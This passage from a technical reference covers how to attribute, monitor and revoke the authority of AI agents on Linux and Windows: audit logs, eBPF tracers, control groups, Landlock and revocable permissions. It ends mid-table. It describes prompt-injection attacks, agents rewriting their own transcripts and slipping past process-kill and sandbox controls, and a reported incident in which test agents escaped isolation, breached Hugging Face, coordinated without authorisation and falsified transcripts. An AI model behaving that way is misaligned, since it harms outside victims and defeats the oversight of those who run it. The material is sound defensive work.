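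With a service account, the payment agent has its own identity and a token that covers payments for all its users, including Alice and Bob. The email agent in effect tells it, "Alice says to pay $1,900." In the calculus this is quoting without delegation, which Abadi and colleagues describe as hardly satisfactory in general. The payment agent may keep a table of limits and refuse requests that exceed them. That would work, and many companies do roughly this, but only the payment agent then enforces the limits, and the bank can't verify that Alice asked for anything.

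With attenuated delegation, Alice's grant goes to an authorisation server that both agents and the bank trust. For the genuine invoice, the email agent asks the server for a narrower grant that names the payment agent, the supplier and the $180 amount. For the forged invoice, it asks for $1,900, and the server refuses because Alice's grant allows at most $200. If the email agent skips the server and tells the payment agent to pay $1,900, the payment agent has no token that the bank would accept for that amount. This protection works only if neither agent can access Alice's own bank token.

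The third arrangement would still let a forged invoice for $190 through, because attenuation limits the size of a mistake but can't detect one. If the $200 limit applies to each invoice separately, ten such invoices would cost Alice $1,900.

If she meant $200 in total, the usual rule for attenuation isn't enough. Suppose the email agent starts two payment agents and gives each a grant of $200. Neither grant is wider than the original, so both satisfy the rule, yet together they allow $400. For a right such as reading a file, it is enough that each grant stays within its parent. For money, the sum has to stay within it:

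amount already spent + all unspent grants ≤ $200

A token can't enforce this by itself, because one copy doesn't change when somebody uses another. Some shared component, probably the bank or the authorisation server, has to keep a running total.

The kernel on Alice's machine can't enforce the $200 limit in any of the three arrangements, because the payment leaves as encrypted data on a network connection and the kernel has no representation of invoices. It could keep Alice's bank token away from the agents and attach the right names to their local actions, but it currently does neither by default. When the payment agent adds the paid invoice to `/home/alice/ledger.csv`, it runs under Alice's UID, 1000, so the kernel identifies it only as Alice, even though the bank has the names of both agents.

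## Recording which actor did what

Suppose Alice opens `build.toml` the next morning and finds a line she doesn't remember writing. The file's owner and modification time don't show whether she or her agent added it. She needs a record that another program made at the time. Her machine may have two, the kernel's audit log and the harness's transcript.

### The Linux audit record, field by field

In Linux's audit system, the kernel produces records and a background program, `auditd`, writes them to a log that only the administrator can normally read. The system ignores ordinary file access until an administrator adds a rule such as this one:

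```text
auditctl -w /home/alice/app/build.toml -p wa -k build-config
```

The rule covers any attempt to open the file for writing or to change its permissions, and it attaches the key `build-config` so people can search for the matching records. The log won't contain the new text because the kernel records that the file was opened, not each write.

The two records below are invented and shortened. In the first, Alice edits the file in nano, a text editor. In the second, the harness writes to the same file for the agent. Alice started both programs from the same terminal window.

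```text
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791370801.412:8841): arch=c000003e
 syscall=257 success=yes exit=3 ppid=4097 pid=4120 auid=1000
 uid=1000 gid=1000 euid=1000 suid=1000 fsuid=1000 tty=pts0
 ses=3 comm="nano" exe="/usr/bin/nano" key="build-config"

type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791372044.087:9016): arch=c000003e
 syscall=257 success=yes exit=22 ppid=4097 pid=4388 auid=1000
 uid=1000 gid=1000 euid=1000 suid=1000 fsuid=1000 tty=pts0
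 ses=3 comm="harness" exe="/usr/local/bin/harness" key="build-config"
```

| Field | Meaning | Alice's edit | Agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `msg` | Time in seconds since 1970, then the event number | Event 8841 | Event 9016 |
| `arch`, `syscall` | Processor type and system call; 257 is `openat`, a form of `open` | Same | Same |
| `success`, `exit` | Whether the call succeeded, and the file descriptor it returned | 3 | 22 |
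| `ppid` | Parent process, here Alice's shell | 4097 | 4097 |
| `pid` | Process that made the call | 4120 | 4388 |
| `auid` | Login UID | 1000 | 1000 |
| `uid`, `euid`, `suid`, `fsuid` | Real, effective, saved and filesystem user IDs | 1000 | 1000 |
| `gid` | Real group ID | 1000 | 1000 |
| `tty` | Terminal | pts0 | pts0 |
| `ses` | Session ID | 3 | 3 |
| `comm` | Short program name, which the process can change | nano | harness |
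| `exe` | Path of the program file | `/usr/bin/nano` | `/usr/local/bin/harness` |
| `key` | Key of the rule that matched | Same | Same |

Companion records with the same event number hold the file's path, owner and mode, the working directory and the command line.

The evidence that the agent made the second edit is therefore the name and path of a program. That is enough if the harness has its own executable and Alice knows where it is installed. But a harness written in JavaScript may appear as `/usr/bin/node`, like many other JavaScript programs on the machine. If the agent makes the edit with a shell command such as `sed`, the record shows `/usr/bin/sed`, just as it would if Alice had typed the command. An investigator then has to follow the parent process IDs back to the harness, which works only if the log also records every program start.

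### The login UID and the session ID

When Alice logs in, the login software stores her user ID, 1000, in the session's first process as the login UID (`auid`), a separate field from `uid`. At the same time, the kernel gives the session a new number, `ses`. Every child process inherits both. If Alice uses `sudo` to run a command as administrator, `uid` becomes 0 but `auid` stays 1000. Changing a login UID that is already set requires a special Linux capability, and an administrator can make the kernel refuse all such changes.

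The kernel keeps these two values alongside the process's credentials but doesn't use them to check file permissions. Linux thus already has one identity for attribution and another for access. This is a useful precedent for agents because the kernel can pass information about an actor through any number of child processes without giving that actor any rights.

What the two fields contain for an agent depends on how the agent starts:

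| How the agent starts | `uid` | `auid` | `ses` |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Alice's terminal | 1000 | 1000 | 3, as for her own programs |
| From her terminal, through `sudo` to the agent's account | 2001 | 1000 | 3 |
| Through a fresh login, such as `ssh localhost` | 1000 | 1000 | A new number |
| As a scheduled job of hers, on most distributions | 1000 | 1000 | A new number |
| In a Docker container with default settings | 0 | Unset | Unset |
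| As a system service under the agent's account | 2001 | Unset | Unset |

Starting the agent through `sudo` comes closest to what Alice wants. A record with `uid=2001` and `auid=1000` identifies both the agent's account and Alice, which file ownership can't do. But it proves only that a process descended from her login switched to the agent's account. It doesn't prove that she delegated anything or identify the task, and it can't distinguish the agent from the test sub-agent, which would have the same values.

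A new login gives the agent its own session number, and the login record links that number to Alice. Neither the number nor the login record shows that the session belongs to an agent, so Alice would have to record that separately.

When a user starts a container through Docker, the audit log doesn't link the container's processes to her. Docker's background service started with the machine and has no login UID, so the processes inherit the unset value, which appears in the log as 4294967295. A proposed audit container ID would address part of this gap. An unset value is also easier to falsify, because a process that has one can set its own login UID without special rights. A service that launches agents should therefore set the login UID before the agent runs.

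### What the harness records

A harness's transcript usually contains Alice's request, the model's replies, and each tool call with its arguments and result, all of which the audit log lacks. Several harnesses can also export traces in OpenTelemetry format, an open standard for monitoring software. All the steps in a request share a trace ID. Each step, such as a tool call, also has its own span ID and refers to the step that caused it. If the harness records a sub-agent's steps under those of its parent, the trace links the two agents, which `auid` can't do.

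Like a delegation token, these identifiers don't reach the kernel, so the audit record doesn't contain them. A harness can pass the trace ID to its child processes in an environment variable, but the audit system doesn't log the environment. The transcript is also incomplete, because a tool call may start a script that starts twenty more programs, and the transcript contains only the command and its output. Alice can match the transcript to the audit record by time and command. This is usually easy for one edit but quickly becomes hard when several agents are working.

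She also has to trust the transcript. The harness writes it under her account, so the agent can usually write to it too. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. Gemini CLI refused because of a filter on shell syntax, not because it protected the file. When resuming a saved session, all three harnesses accepted an altered session record and passed the inserted text to the model as a user message in all eight runs per harness.

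Anyone reading such a transcript could conclude that Alice requested something she never mentioned, and the resumed agent could make the same mistake and act on it. Codex CLI's approval record has a similar weakness because the agent can write to the file that stores the reviewer's verdict.

Transcripts are still good evidence if nobody has tampered with them. In all 15 runs of another experiment, content that the agent had fetched from outside was still in the transcript after the task. Alice's transcript would probably also contain the planted sentence about her SSH key, and she could find out which document it came from. The audit log would not include that sentence, only a record that the key file was opened, and only if somebody had written a rule to log it.

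The harness can send each log entry to another account or machine as soon as it writes the entry, so that the agent can't change it afterwards. This doesn't help if the entry was false from the start. A model's summary of its work may also include commands it never ran, so an investigator should rely on the logged tool calls instead.

Li and colleagues rank trustworthy audit among their highest-priority open problems. They want an append-only log outside the agent and a link from each action to the input that caused it. Sharma and Shah call this link decision lineage and observe that ordinary monitoring, which covers processor time, memory and processes, doesn't provide it. The audit log can serve as the outside record for system calls, but it doesn't link each call to the input that caused it.

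### Matching a model's request to system calls with eBPF

On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel checks that each program will finish and will access only permitted memory, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process start or a call to a particular function. A monitoring tool can use eBPF to observe an agent without changing the harness.

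Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine two streams of events. The first is the agent's conversation with its model. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads it inside the harness process, just before encryption and just after decryption. The second stream consists of system calls by the harness and its descendants. AgentSight links a system call to a model's reply with three clues:

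- The calling process descends from the agent.
- The call comes shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the call's arguments.

A second language model then reads the combined trace and looks for actions that don't fit the task. In one test, a project's documentation led an agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the machine's list of accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model recognised the attack. Alice's case involves the same type of attack, and the trace would show her the instruction and the actions that followed from it.

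The three clues together do not always establish the cause, although Zheng and colleagues say they do so definitively. Suppose the harness runs two test sub-agents as loops inside its own process, and both request `make test` within a few milliseconds of each other. The process tree, timing and arguments are then the same for both, so AgentSight cannot reliably match each build to the request that started it. Timing also fails if a build script runs for ten minutes before it overwrites a file, because the write falls far outside the window, although the process tree still connects it to the agent.

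The match fails altogether if the later process doesn't descend from the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs an hourly job in the system's scheduler. An hour later, the scheduler starts the job, which opens a connection to an attacker's machine. By then the agent may have exited, and it was never the scheduler's parent.

AgentLoupe doesn't try to match events afterwards. It attaches a label to the agent's activity and lets the kernel events carry it along. For the scheduled job, this works as follows:

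1. The agent sends a new prompt to its model, and AgentLoupe gives the sending thread a fresh number.
2. Child processes inherit the number.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the number with the file.
4. When another process later opens or executes that file, the process takes over the number.
5. Its network connections take over the number as well.

The scheduler's connection therefore has the same number as the prompt that led to the job. Each independent prompt gets a new number with a reference to the old one, because otherwise everything on the machine might be joined in a single chain. In a second test, one session left a harmful instruction in a project file and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

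Bao and colleagues give two demonstrations and acknowledge that they haven't measured how often a label spreads too far or fails to spread. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both cases follows convincingly from its design, but they haven't run the two tools side by side on such cases.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files in a similar way but doesn't read the conversation with the model, so its label connects an event to the agent's activity, not to a particular request. When a labelled child process exits, Agent-Warden also labels its parent, even if no data passed between them. It deliberately links too much so that a short-lived helper process can't break the chain.

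The added running time is modest. The table gives the slowdown on three programming workloads, averaged over three runs in the first test and five in the others.

| Tool and tester | Understanding a repository | Writing code | Compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| AgentLoupe without spreading labels | 1.7% | 3.1% | −0.1% |
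| AgentLoupe in full | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

A monitor can't make compilation faster, so the negative overhead figure gives some idea of the measurement noise. Cui and colleagues report that Agent-Warden adds between 0.2% and 3.5% overhead on their own workloads. Performance alone is probably no reason to leave agents unlabelled.

Deciding what the label should mean is harder. If Alice opens a file that the agent wrote, AgentLoupe gives her editor the agent's number, and then gives the same number to the next file she saves. This helps an investigator find what the agent may have influenced, but it doesn't answer Alice's question about `build.toml`, because her own edit would also carry the agent's number. She needs a label that stays with the actor and, if she wants to trace influence, a second one that spreads as AgentLoupe's does.

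### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of cybersecurity skills in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Neither company knew at first that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so the incident is an unusually well-documented test of attribution. Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

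| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an evaluation run, with no sign yet of a connection |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were likely responsible and informs Hugging Face |
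| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not tell whose system it was. It also didn't know which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

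According to the timeline quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later used the agent's own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Even a list this detailed doesn't necessarily identify the organisation behind the actions.

The two companies made the connection by comparing what each had found. On 20 July, OpenAI staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

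### What a label on OpenAI's machines would have shown

If the kernels on OpenAI's machines had labelled every process with its evaluation run, model and task, investigators could have started from a suspicious connection and looked up the run that made it. This would have been valuable given how many agents were involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without authorisation and about 700 that took part in the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents ran on two different models.

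The agents had chosen their own names for these messages. METR's investigators at first thought one name, PHASEONE, referred to a stage of a project, and learned only during their third visit that it belonged to an agent. A label from the kernel wouldn't depend on the name an agent chooses.

But the label would have been lost at any service the agents shared. Many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to an internal software repository with one common credential, which OpenAI removed from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the intrusion. A service whose callers share a credential can't tell them apart by login, and the kernel attributes the service's outgoing requests to the service itself, as on Alice's machine. The label would have had to accompany each request into the service and any outgoing request that resulted.

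The record would also have been only as reliable as the kernel that kept it. OpenAI reports that agents gained administrator rights on some of the machines involved. On those machines, investigators could trust only records that had already been sent to another system.

A process label would also have missed much of how the agents organised themselves. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. That agent hadn't started the others as child processes, so the kernel had no parent-child link to record. A label that spreads through shared data, like AgentLoupe's, might have caught the connection, but because about 1,200 agents used one message board, it might also have linked nearly all of them to each other.

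Falsified transcripts are a stronger argument for a separate kernel record. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both can be true if they refer to different records, but METR didn't set out to check OpenAI's claims. A kernel log of program starts would have let an investigator compare the two commands, as long as the kernel was still intact.

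Better attribution might not have changed the outcome. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, an alert led OpenAI's responders to the same type of evaluation. They knew which activity had caused the alert, and the staff on call advised that the activity didn't need to stop.

### What Hugging Face could have seen

None of these labels would have reached Hugging Face, because network packets don't carry a kernel's labels to other machines. If Hugging Face had labelled the processes on its own machines, the labels would have identified its own services, not the outsider who made them act.

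An agent can identify itself to another company only by sending something that company can verify, such as the tokens with nested actors described earlier. These agents used other people's credentials, so any record based on the login would have named the wrong party. Agents that have left their permitted environment have no reason to present a token that names them. OpenAI could have forced all outgoing traffic through a gateway that added such a token, but the agents had found ways around its network controls.

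Labels could have shortened the search on OpenAI's side. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, OpenAI staff with labelled connection records could have checked whether any of their own runs had contacted Hugging Face's systems. Some of the agents' traffic went through other companies' services, so a search by destination alone might have missed it. For those connections, Hugging Face would still have had to share the account and server names from its investigation, as it did on 20 July.

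## Stopping an agent and withdrawing its authority

Suppose Alice discovers that her agent added the strange line to `build.toml` and is still running. Closing its terminal window may not stop it. She has to find all the agent's processes, stop them, withdraw the rights they hold, and deal with whatever they have already sent elsewhere. Linux and Windows have good tools for the first two steps. The last two are harder because a process's rights and effects can outlast it.

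### Why a process ID is not enough

The harness in the running example has process ID 4388, so Alice could type `kill 4388`. That ends the harness but may leave its child processes running. When a process's parent exits, Linux assigns it a new parent, usually process 1. Alice can then no longer trace the process to the agent through its parent.

A process group is a set of processes that can receive a signal together, which is how Ctrl-C stops several connected commands at once. But a child process can leave the group by calling `setsid`. Background services routinely do this to survive a logout, so a test script that starts a local database may detach it without intending to hide it. Alice could list the agent's descendants and kill them one by one, but one of them may start another process after she makes the list. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can kill everything under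 UID 2001, though this also ends any other job under that account.

A harness's task list can also be misleading. When a model starts a long command in the background, the harness assigns the command a task ID for checking on it or stopping it. Suppose the harness starts a shell, process 5100, which starts a test server, process 5103. If the task ID refers to 5100, stopping the task may end the shell and leave the server running.

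Li and colleagues tested this in three harnesses, with five runs each. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running with process 1 as its parent. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them, and the IDs it listed referred to the wrapper shell. Codex CLI stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. The researchers have notified the vendors, and later versions may behave differently. Alice should check the system's process list before she trusts a report that a task has stopped.

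### Control groups and job objects

A Linux control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that the kernel tracks together, mostly to limit their memory and processor time. A child process starts in its parent's group and stays there even if it calls `setsid` or its parent exits. If a launcher puts the harness into a new group before the harness runs, every process the harness starts will normally be in that group too.

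The group appears as a directory, and Alice or a supervising program controls it through files:

- `cgroup.procs` lists the processes in the group.
- Writing 1 to `cgroup.freeze` suspends every process in the group and its subgroups.
- Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill`, available since Linux 5.14, kills them all, including any that start during the operation.
- `cgroup.events` shows whether the freeze is complete and whether any live process remains.

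Killing the group destroys the agent's process tree and closes its files and network connections, so freezing the group first lets Alice inspect them. However, a frozen process keeps its locks, and the kernel may still send data that the process had already handed to it.

Killing the group gives programs no chance to finish writing a file. Li and colleagues recommend a stop signal followed by a grace period. This suits an agent stuck in a loop, but one following a planted instruction could use the extra time to do more damage.

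A Windows job object does much the same. The launcher creates a job and assigns the harness to it, and child processes join automatically unless the job's settings let them break away. A single call to `TerminateJobObject` ends them all. The launcher can also have Windows end them when the last handle to the job closes, which helps if the launcher crashes. Windows has no documented call for freezing a job.

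An agent can get around Linux control groups and Windows job objects by asking a service to start a process. On Linux, if the agent asks Docker, the service manager or the job scheduler to run a command, the new process isn't in the agent's control group. On Windows, a process that the agent creates through the management service WMI starts outside the agent's job. A sandbox therefore has to block access to these services or make them put the new process in the agent's control group or job.

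Stopping an agent through its control group also depends on who may move processes between groups. Many Linux systems let each user manage part of the group hierarchy, so an agent running as Alice may be able to move itself to another group within her part. The launcher can prevent this by hiding the control files from the agent or by having an administrator own them.

### Rights that survive a permission change

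Killing the processes takes away some of their rights. Alice may prefer to withdraw only one right and let the agent continue. For example, she can remove the agent's entry from the access list of `build.toml`, which works only if the agent has its own account. The kernel will then refuse the agent's next attempt to open the file.

A process can keep using an open file descriptor after this change because the kernel doesn't repeat the permission check at each write. The same is true if Alice changes the file's mode or deletes its name. Linux has no general system call for cancelling a descriptor in another process. SELinux, a label-based security module, does check again at the next read or write if a label or the policy has changed since the process opened the file. However, it can't check access through memory that the process has already mapped to the file.

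A token for a network service also keeps working, because changing a file permission on Alice's machine doesn't affect the service that accepts it. She can ask the authorisation server to revoke the token, but many services check only its signature and expiry date, so they will accept it until it expires. A service that checks every token with the authorisation server can refuse it sooner, but each check requires an extra request. Alice should also revoke any refresh token, or the agent could use it to get a new access token.

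The harness may also have stored approvals. If Alice once chose "don't ask again" for a command, the rule may be in a settings file that the next session loads, in which case restarting the harness doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues tested three harnesses, and none restored the previous permission mode when resuming a session. Claude Code did restore a scheduled task, but the task did not run during the test, which used the harness without its interactive interface.

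Jobs in the system scheduler can run without the harness or the session. An agent with UID 1000 can also add a command to Alice's shell startup file, and the command will run when she next opens a terminal. The agent can leave notes for later sessions too. In scripted tests by Li and colleagues, all three harnesses loaded an agent's notes into the model's input at the next session. After the notes were deleted, a copy remained in the earlier transcript.

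Scheduled jobs also raise the question of whose permission they depend on. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export, after which the organisation revokes the grant to the agent's manager. The export must not run if its authority came entirely from that grant, but it may run if an independent grant remains.

A list of current rights isn't enough to determine who should lose access after a revocation. Suppose Alice lets the agent read a file, and the agent passes that right to the test sub-agent. In a second case, Alice also gives the sub-agent the right directly. If Alice then revokes the agent's right, the sub-agent should lose access in the first case and keep it in the second. But a system that records only who can currently pass authority to whom, directly or through others, would have the same record in both cases, because Alice can reach both agents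 and the agent can reach the sub-agent. The system has to store enough about the individual grants to distinguish the two cases.

### An experiment on lingering authority

If nobody withdraws a permission, an agent often keeps it after finishing the work that required it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named after this problem. It presents PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools that ends temporary permissions automatically. PORTICO follows a contract, written in advance, that lists the agent's initial permissions, the ones it may request later, and the events that end them.

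One example task is to add a timeout setting to a file called `api.py` and carry it over into `serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to `api.py` and its test.
2. It requests access to `serialization.py`. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for this file, this kind of access and this grant.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
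4. The tests pass, and PORTICO invalidates the handles.
5. If the agent tries to use an old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

PORTICO extends or ends a grant based on trusted events, such as the result of a test it started itself or a person's decision to revoke the grant. The model can't do either by writing that it has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent tried to reread a file after the grant should have ended, PORTICO refused in every run and the other version allowed it in every run. In a separate scripted test of six late writes, PORTICO blocked all six and the other version executed all six. The result was the same in six further cases in which a real model tried to write files, change Git data or use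 the network.

These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they provide little evidence of how often agents misuse old permissions. The tests deliberately prompted the reuse of an old handle, and the comparison system was certain to accept it because it had no revocation.

Tighter control of permissions reduced the amount of work completed. On a set of coding tasks that often needed extra files, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed allow list. PORTICO stayed within the contract in every run, while the allow list did so in 92% of runs. Without the option to request more access, PORTICO's success rate fell to 21%. In a supplementary test on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup, and the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it,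 and sometimes the model didn't ask for a new grant.

PORTICO also has to control every route to a file, because it can't stop a program that bypasses its tools. It can't make the model forget what it has read. If several calls run at once, PORTICO may approve one just before the permission ends, and that call can still take effect afterwards unless PORTICO checks the handle again immediately before the action. The test system didn't have this problem because it handled one request at a time.

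### Changing a Landlock sandbox while it runs

A kernel sandbox could enforce a withdrawal of authority on every tool the agent uses, but Landlock doesn't let a supervisor change the rules of a running process. Only the process itself can add rules, and it can't remove any. It can add up to 16 layers of rules, and an access succeeds only if every layer allows it.

This strictness makes Landlock safe to use without an administrator. If a program could remove its own restrictions, so could malicious code that took it over. But if Alice no longer trusts a running sub-agent, she can't rely on it to restrict itself further, so the harness has to kill it and start a new one under different rules.

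On 15 February 2026, Wang (2026), in *[RFC] Landlock*, proposed "mutable domains" to the kernel's security mailing list. (A domain is the set of Landlock restrictions in force on a process.) Each layer could have two sets of rules. The first would be fixed, as now, while a supervisor such as the harness could change the second as the process runs. An access would succeed only if, in every layer:

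fixed rules allow it **or** supervisor's rules allow it

The harness could, for instance, put the system's programs in the fixed rules and grant write access to Alice's project in its own rules. To withdraw the write access, it would delete that rule and commit the change. The kernel would apply all the committed changes together, so a check already in progress would use either entirely the old rules or entirely the new ones. The supervisor could not withdraw anything the fixed rules allow, so the harness would have to decide in advance which rights should be revocable.

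The proposal would not stop a process from reading and writing files it already has open. Wang did not settle whether the kernel should recheck two special operations, shortening a file and sending commands to a device, each time the process attempts them. He preferred rechecking because it is more flexible, but it would slow these operations.

The support from maintainers is encouraging but does not amount to acceptance. According to Tingmao Wang, Mickaël Salaün, who maintains Landlock, suggested a large part of the design. Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 0/9] Landlock supervise*, called an earlier version "very promising". That version would have let a supervisor answer access requests as they arose. Wang noted in the same discussion that killing a stuck supervisor would deny the pending request, which is the safe outcome.

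Justin Suess (2026), another participant on the mailing list, replied to the February proposal by listing several ways a process might end up supervising itself. Checking parent-child relationships may not prevent this, because processes can send each other file descriptors. He suggested that the descriptor used to restrict a child should work only once. For a later stage, when the kernel would notify the supervisor of refused requests, he favoured a new interface over extending either of two existing ones. One of these, fanotify, currently requires administrator rights for decisions that block an access, which would undermine Landlock's main advantage of working without such rights.

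Wang and Salaün had planned to add a "quiet" flag to suppress log entries for expected refusals, then mutable domains, then notifications. By autumn 2026, Landlock's development code included the quiet flag, and recent changes concerned tracing, namespaces and Linux capabilities. Mutable domains still appear to be a proposal. Wang described the prototype as largely generated, somewhat buggy and unreviewed, so Alice can't yet use it to withdraw a right from her agent.

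### Effects already sent elsewhere

Stopping the agent doesn't undo its work. Some harnesses can restore files and the conversation to an earlier checkpoint, which may be enough for `build.toml`. Li and colleagues want a log that records each step before it runs, so that the harness can undo reversible steps. But they consider even the definition of rollback an open problem for effects that have left the sandbox.

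Alice has to respond to each effect separately. She can ask a registry to withdraw a package, ask a supplier to return a payment, or send a correction after a mistaken email. If the agent may have read her SSH key, she has to create a new key and remove the old one from every server that accepts it. She should halt the agent before she creates the new key, or it could read that key too.

### One withdrawal under three designs

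Suppose the test sub-agent runs under UID 2001, and `build.toml` has an access-list entry for that account. At 14:00 the sub-agent receives a one-hour token for a package registry. At 14:05 it opens `build.toml` for writing. It also schedules a job to publish packages at 14:45 and saves a copy of the token for that job. At 14:09 it publishes a package itself. Alice withdraws her permission at 14:10.

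In the first design, she only removes the access-list entry. In the second, she also kills the sub-agent's control group. In the third, the sub-agent was given a reference instead of the registry token, and a proxy under another account exchanges the reference for the token on each request. At 14:10 a supervising program freezes the control group, tells the proxy to reject the reference, removes the access-list entry, cancels the scheduled job, and kills the group.

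The table shows what the sub-agent and its job can still do, assuming that the registry accepts the token until it expires and that the sub-agent has no other way out of its control group.

| Time | Permission change only | Permission change and group kill | Coordinated withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05–14:09 | Edit the file; publish packages | The same | The same, with publishing through the proxy |
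| 14:10–14:44 | Edit through the open descriptor; publish packages | Nothing | Nothing |
| 14:45–14:59 | The same; the job can also publish | The job can publish | Nothing |
| From 15:00 | Edit through the open descriptor; the job runs but can't publish | The job runs but can't publish | Nothing |

The first design could easily mislead Alice. If she tests it by trying to open `build.toml` from the agent's account, the kernel denies access, but the sub-agent can keep editing the file through its open file descriptor until its process ends or closes the descriptor.

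Killing the group solves that problem but leaves the job 15 minutes in which to publish packages. If the sub-agent had sent the one-hour token to another machine, somebody there could still use it until 15:00. If the token instead lasted five minutes and the sub-agent had to renew it through a service that Alice could switch off, any copy would be useless by 14:15.

The coordinated withdrawal stops both the sub-agent and the job, but it requires the most preparation. The proxy has to support the registry's protocol, and the supervisor has to track every job and service the sub-agent has used. If the supervisor misses the scheduled job, it will still run at 14:45, though the proxy will reject the job's reference. Under all three designs, the package from 14:09 remains on the registry, where other people may already have installed it.

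## Specifying the smallest sufficient kernel primitive

The coordinated withdrawal at 14:10 worked only because a supervising program had a list of every process, token and scheduled job that belonged to the sub-agent. The kernel could keep part of that list more reliably, because it creates every process on the machine. The specification below describes the least the kernel would have to store. It is this reference's own synthesis from the tasks described so far, not a published standard or an existing product.

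### A test for what belongs in a kernel

Liedtke designed microkernels, which leave file systems, device drivers and most memory management to ordinary programs. In *On µ-Kernel Construction* (1995), he accepted a concept inside the kernel only if moving it outside, where people could write competing versions, would prevent the system from doing something it has to do. Linux has never followed this rule, but the rule is still a good test for an addition, because a mistake in kernel code can expose the whole machine and Alice can't replace that code with something she prefers.

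If the harness keeps the list of agents, an agent running under the same account can alter it. A supervising program under another account could protect the list, but a process may start and exit before the supervisor detects it, and the kernel doesn't check the list when it handles an `open` call. Liedtke similarly concluded that, for messages between programs, the kernel has to supply identifiers that are unique in space and time, or the receiver can't reliably identify the sender. He rejected credentials that programs issue themselves, because a holder could copy them to an untrusted program. He also rejected encryption for local messages, because it was far too slow and users have to trust the kernel anyway.

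A description of the agent's task can stay outside the kernel. The program that starts the agent can write "repair the build" in an ordinary log, next to a number that the kernel supplies.

### Four fields and six rules

The kernel would attach a label to every process of an agent, with four fields:

- The actor identifier is a number for one running agent or sub-agent. The kernel doesn't reuse it until the machine restarts.
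- The delegator is the account the agent acts for, here Alice's UID, 1000.
- The authority ceiling is the set of operations that the agent may perform at most.
- The session identifier is a number shared by all the processes that work under one delegation.

Six rules govern the label:

1. Only a trusted launcher can start a session and create its first label.
2. Child processes inherit the label.
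3. A process cannot remove its label.
4. A ceiling can narrow but never widen. An agent may start a sub-agent with a new actor identifier and an equal or smaller ceiling, without help from the launcher.
5. Audit records contain the label, and a local service can read the label of any process that connects to it.
6. Alice or the launcher can revoke the session as a unit. The kernel then refuses every further request from its processes and kills them.

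The launcher is a small program that an administrator installs once. Alice's terminal sends it a request to start the harness, and the launcher gets the requesting account from the kernel, so Bob can't start a session in Alice's name.

In the simplest version, the agent still runs under UID 1000, keeps the conveniences of that account, and is subject to the ordinary permission check. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the kernel logs the actor identifiers of both. An investigator can then reconstruct "tester for (agent for Alice)" from the log, so the label doesn't need to contain the whole chain.

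Because the label belongs to a process, a harness that runs two sub-agents as loops inside one process gives both the same label. *Quine* (2026) describes a runtime in which every agent is its own process and the process ID serves as its identity. Labels would suit that design well, but the process ID can't replace the actor identifier. It is unique only while the process exists, and every shell command that an agent runs as a separate process has a different ID.

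### The access rule, with small sets

Let R(d) be the operations that the delegator's account currently permits, and let C(p) be the ceiling of process p. While the session is live, the kernel applies this rule:

p may perform operation x only if x ∈ R(d) ∩ C(p)

When p starts a sub-agent q, the kernel also requires:

C(q) ⊆ C(p)

Suppose the launcher has mistakenly included Bob's payroll file in the agent's ceiling. The sets below leave out system programs and libraries:

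- R(Alice) = {read build.toml, write build.toml, read tests, write tests, read key}
- C(agent) = {read build.toml, write build.toml, read tests, read payroll}
- C(tester) = {read build.toml, read tests}

| Operation | In Alice's rights | In agent's ceiling | Agent may do it | Tester may do it |
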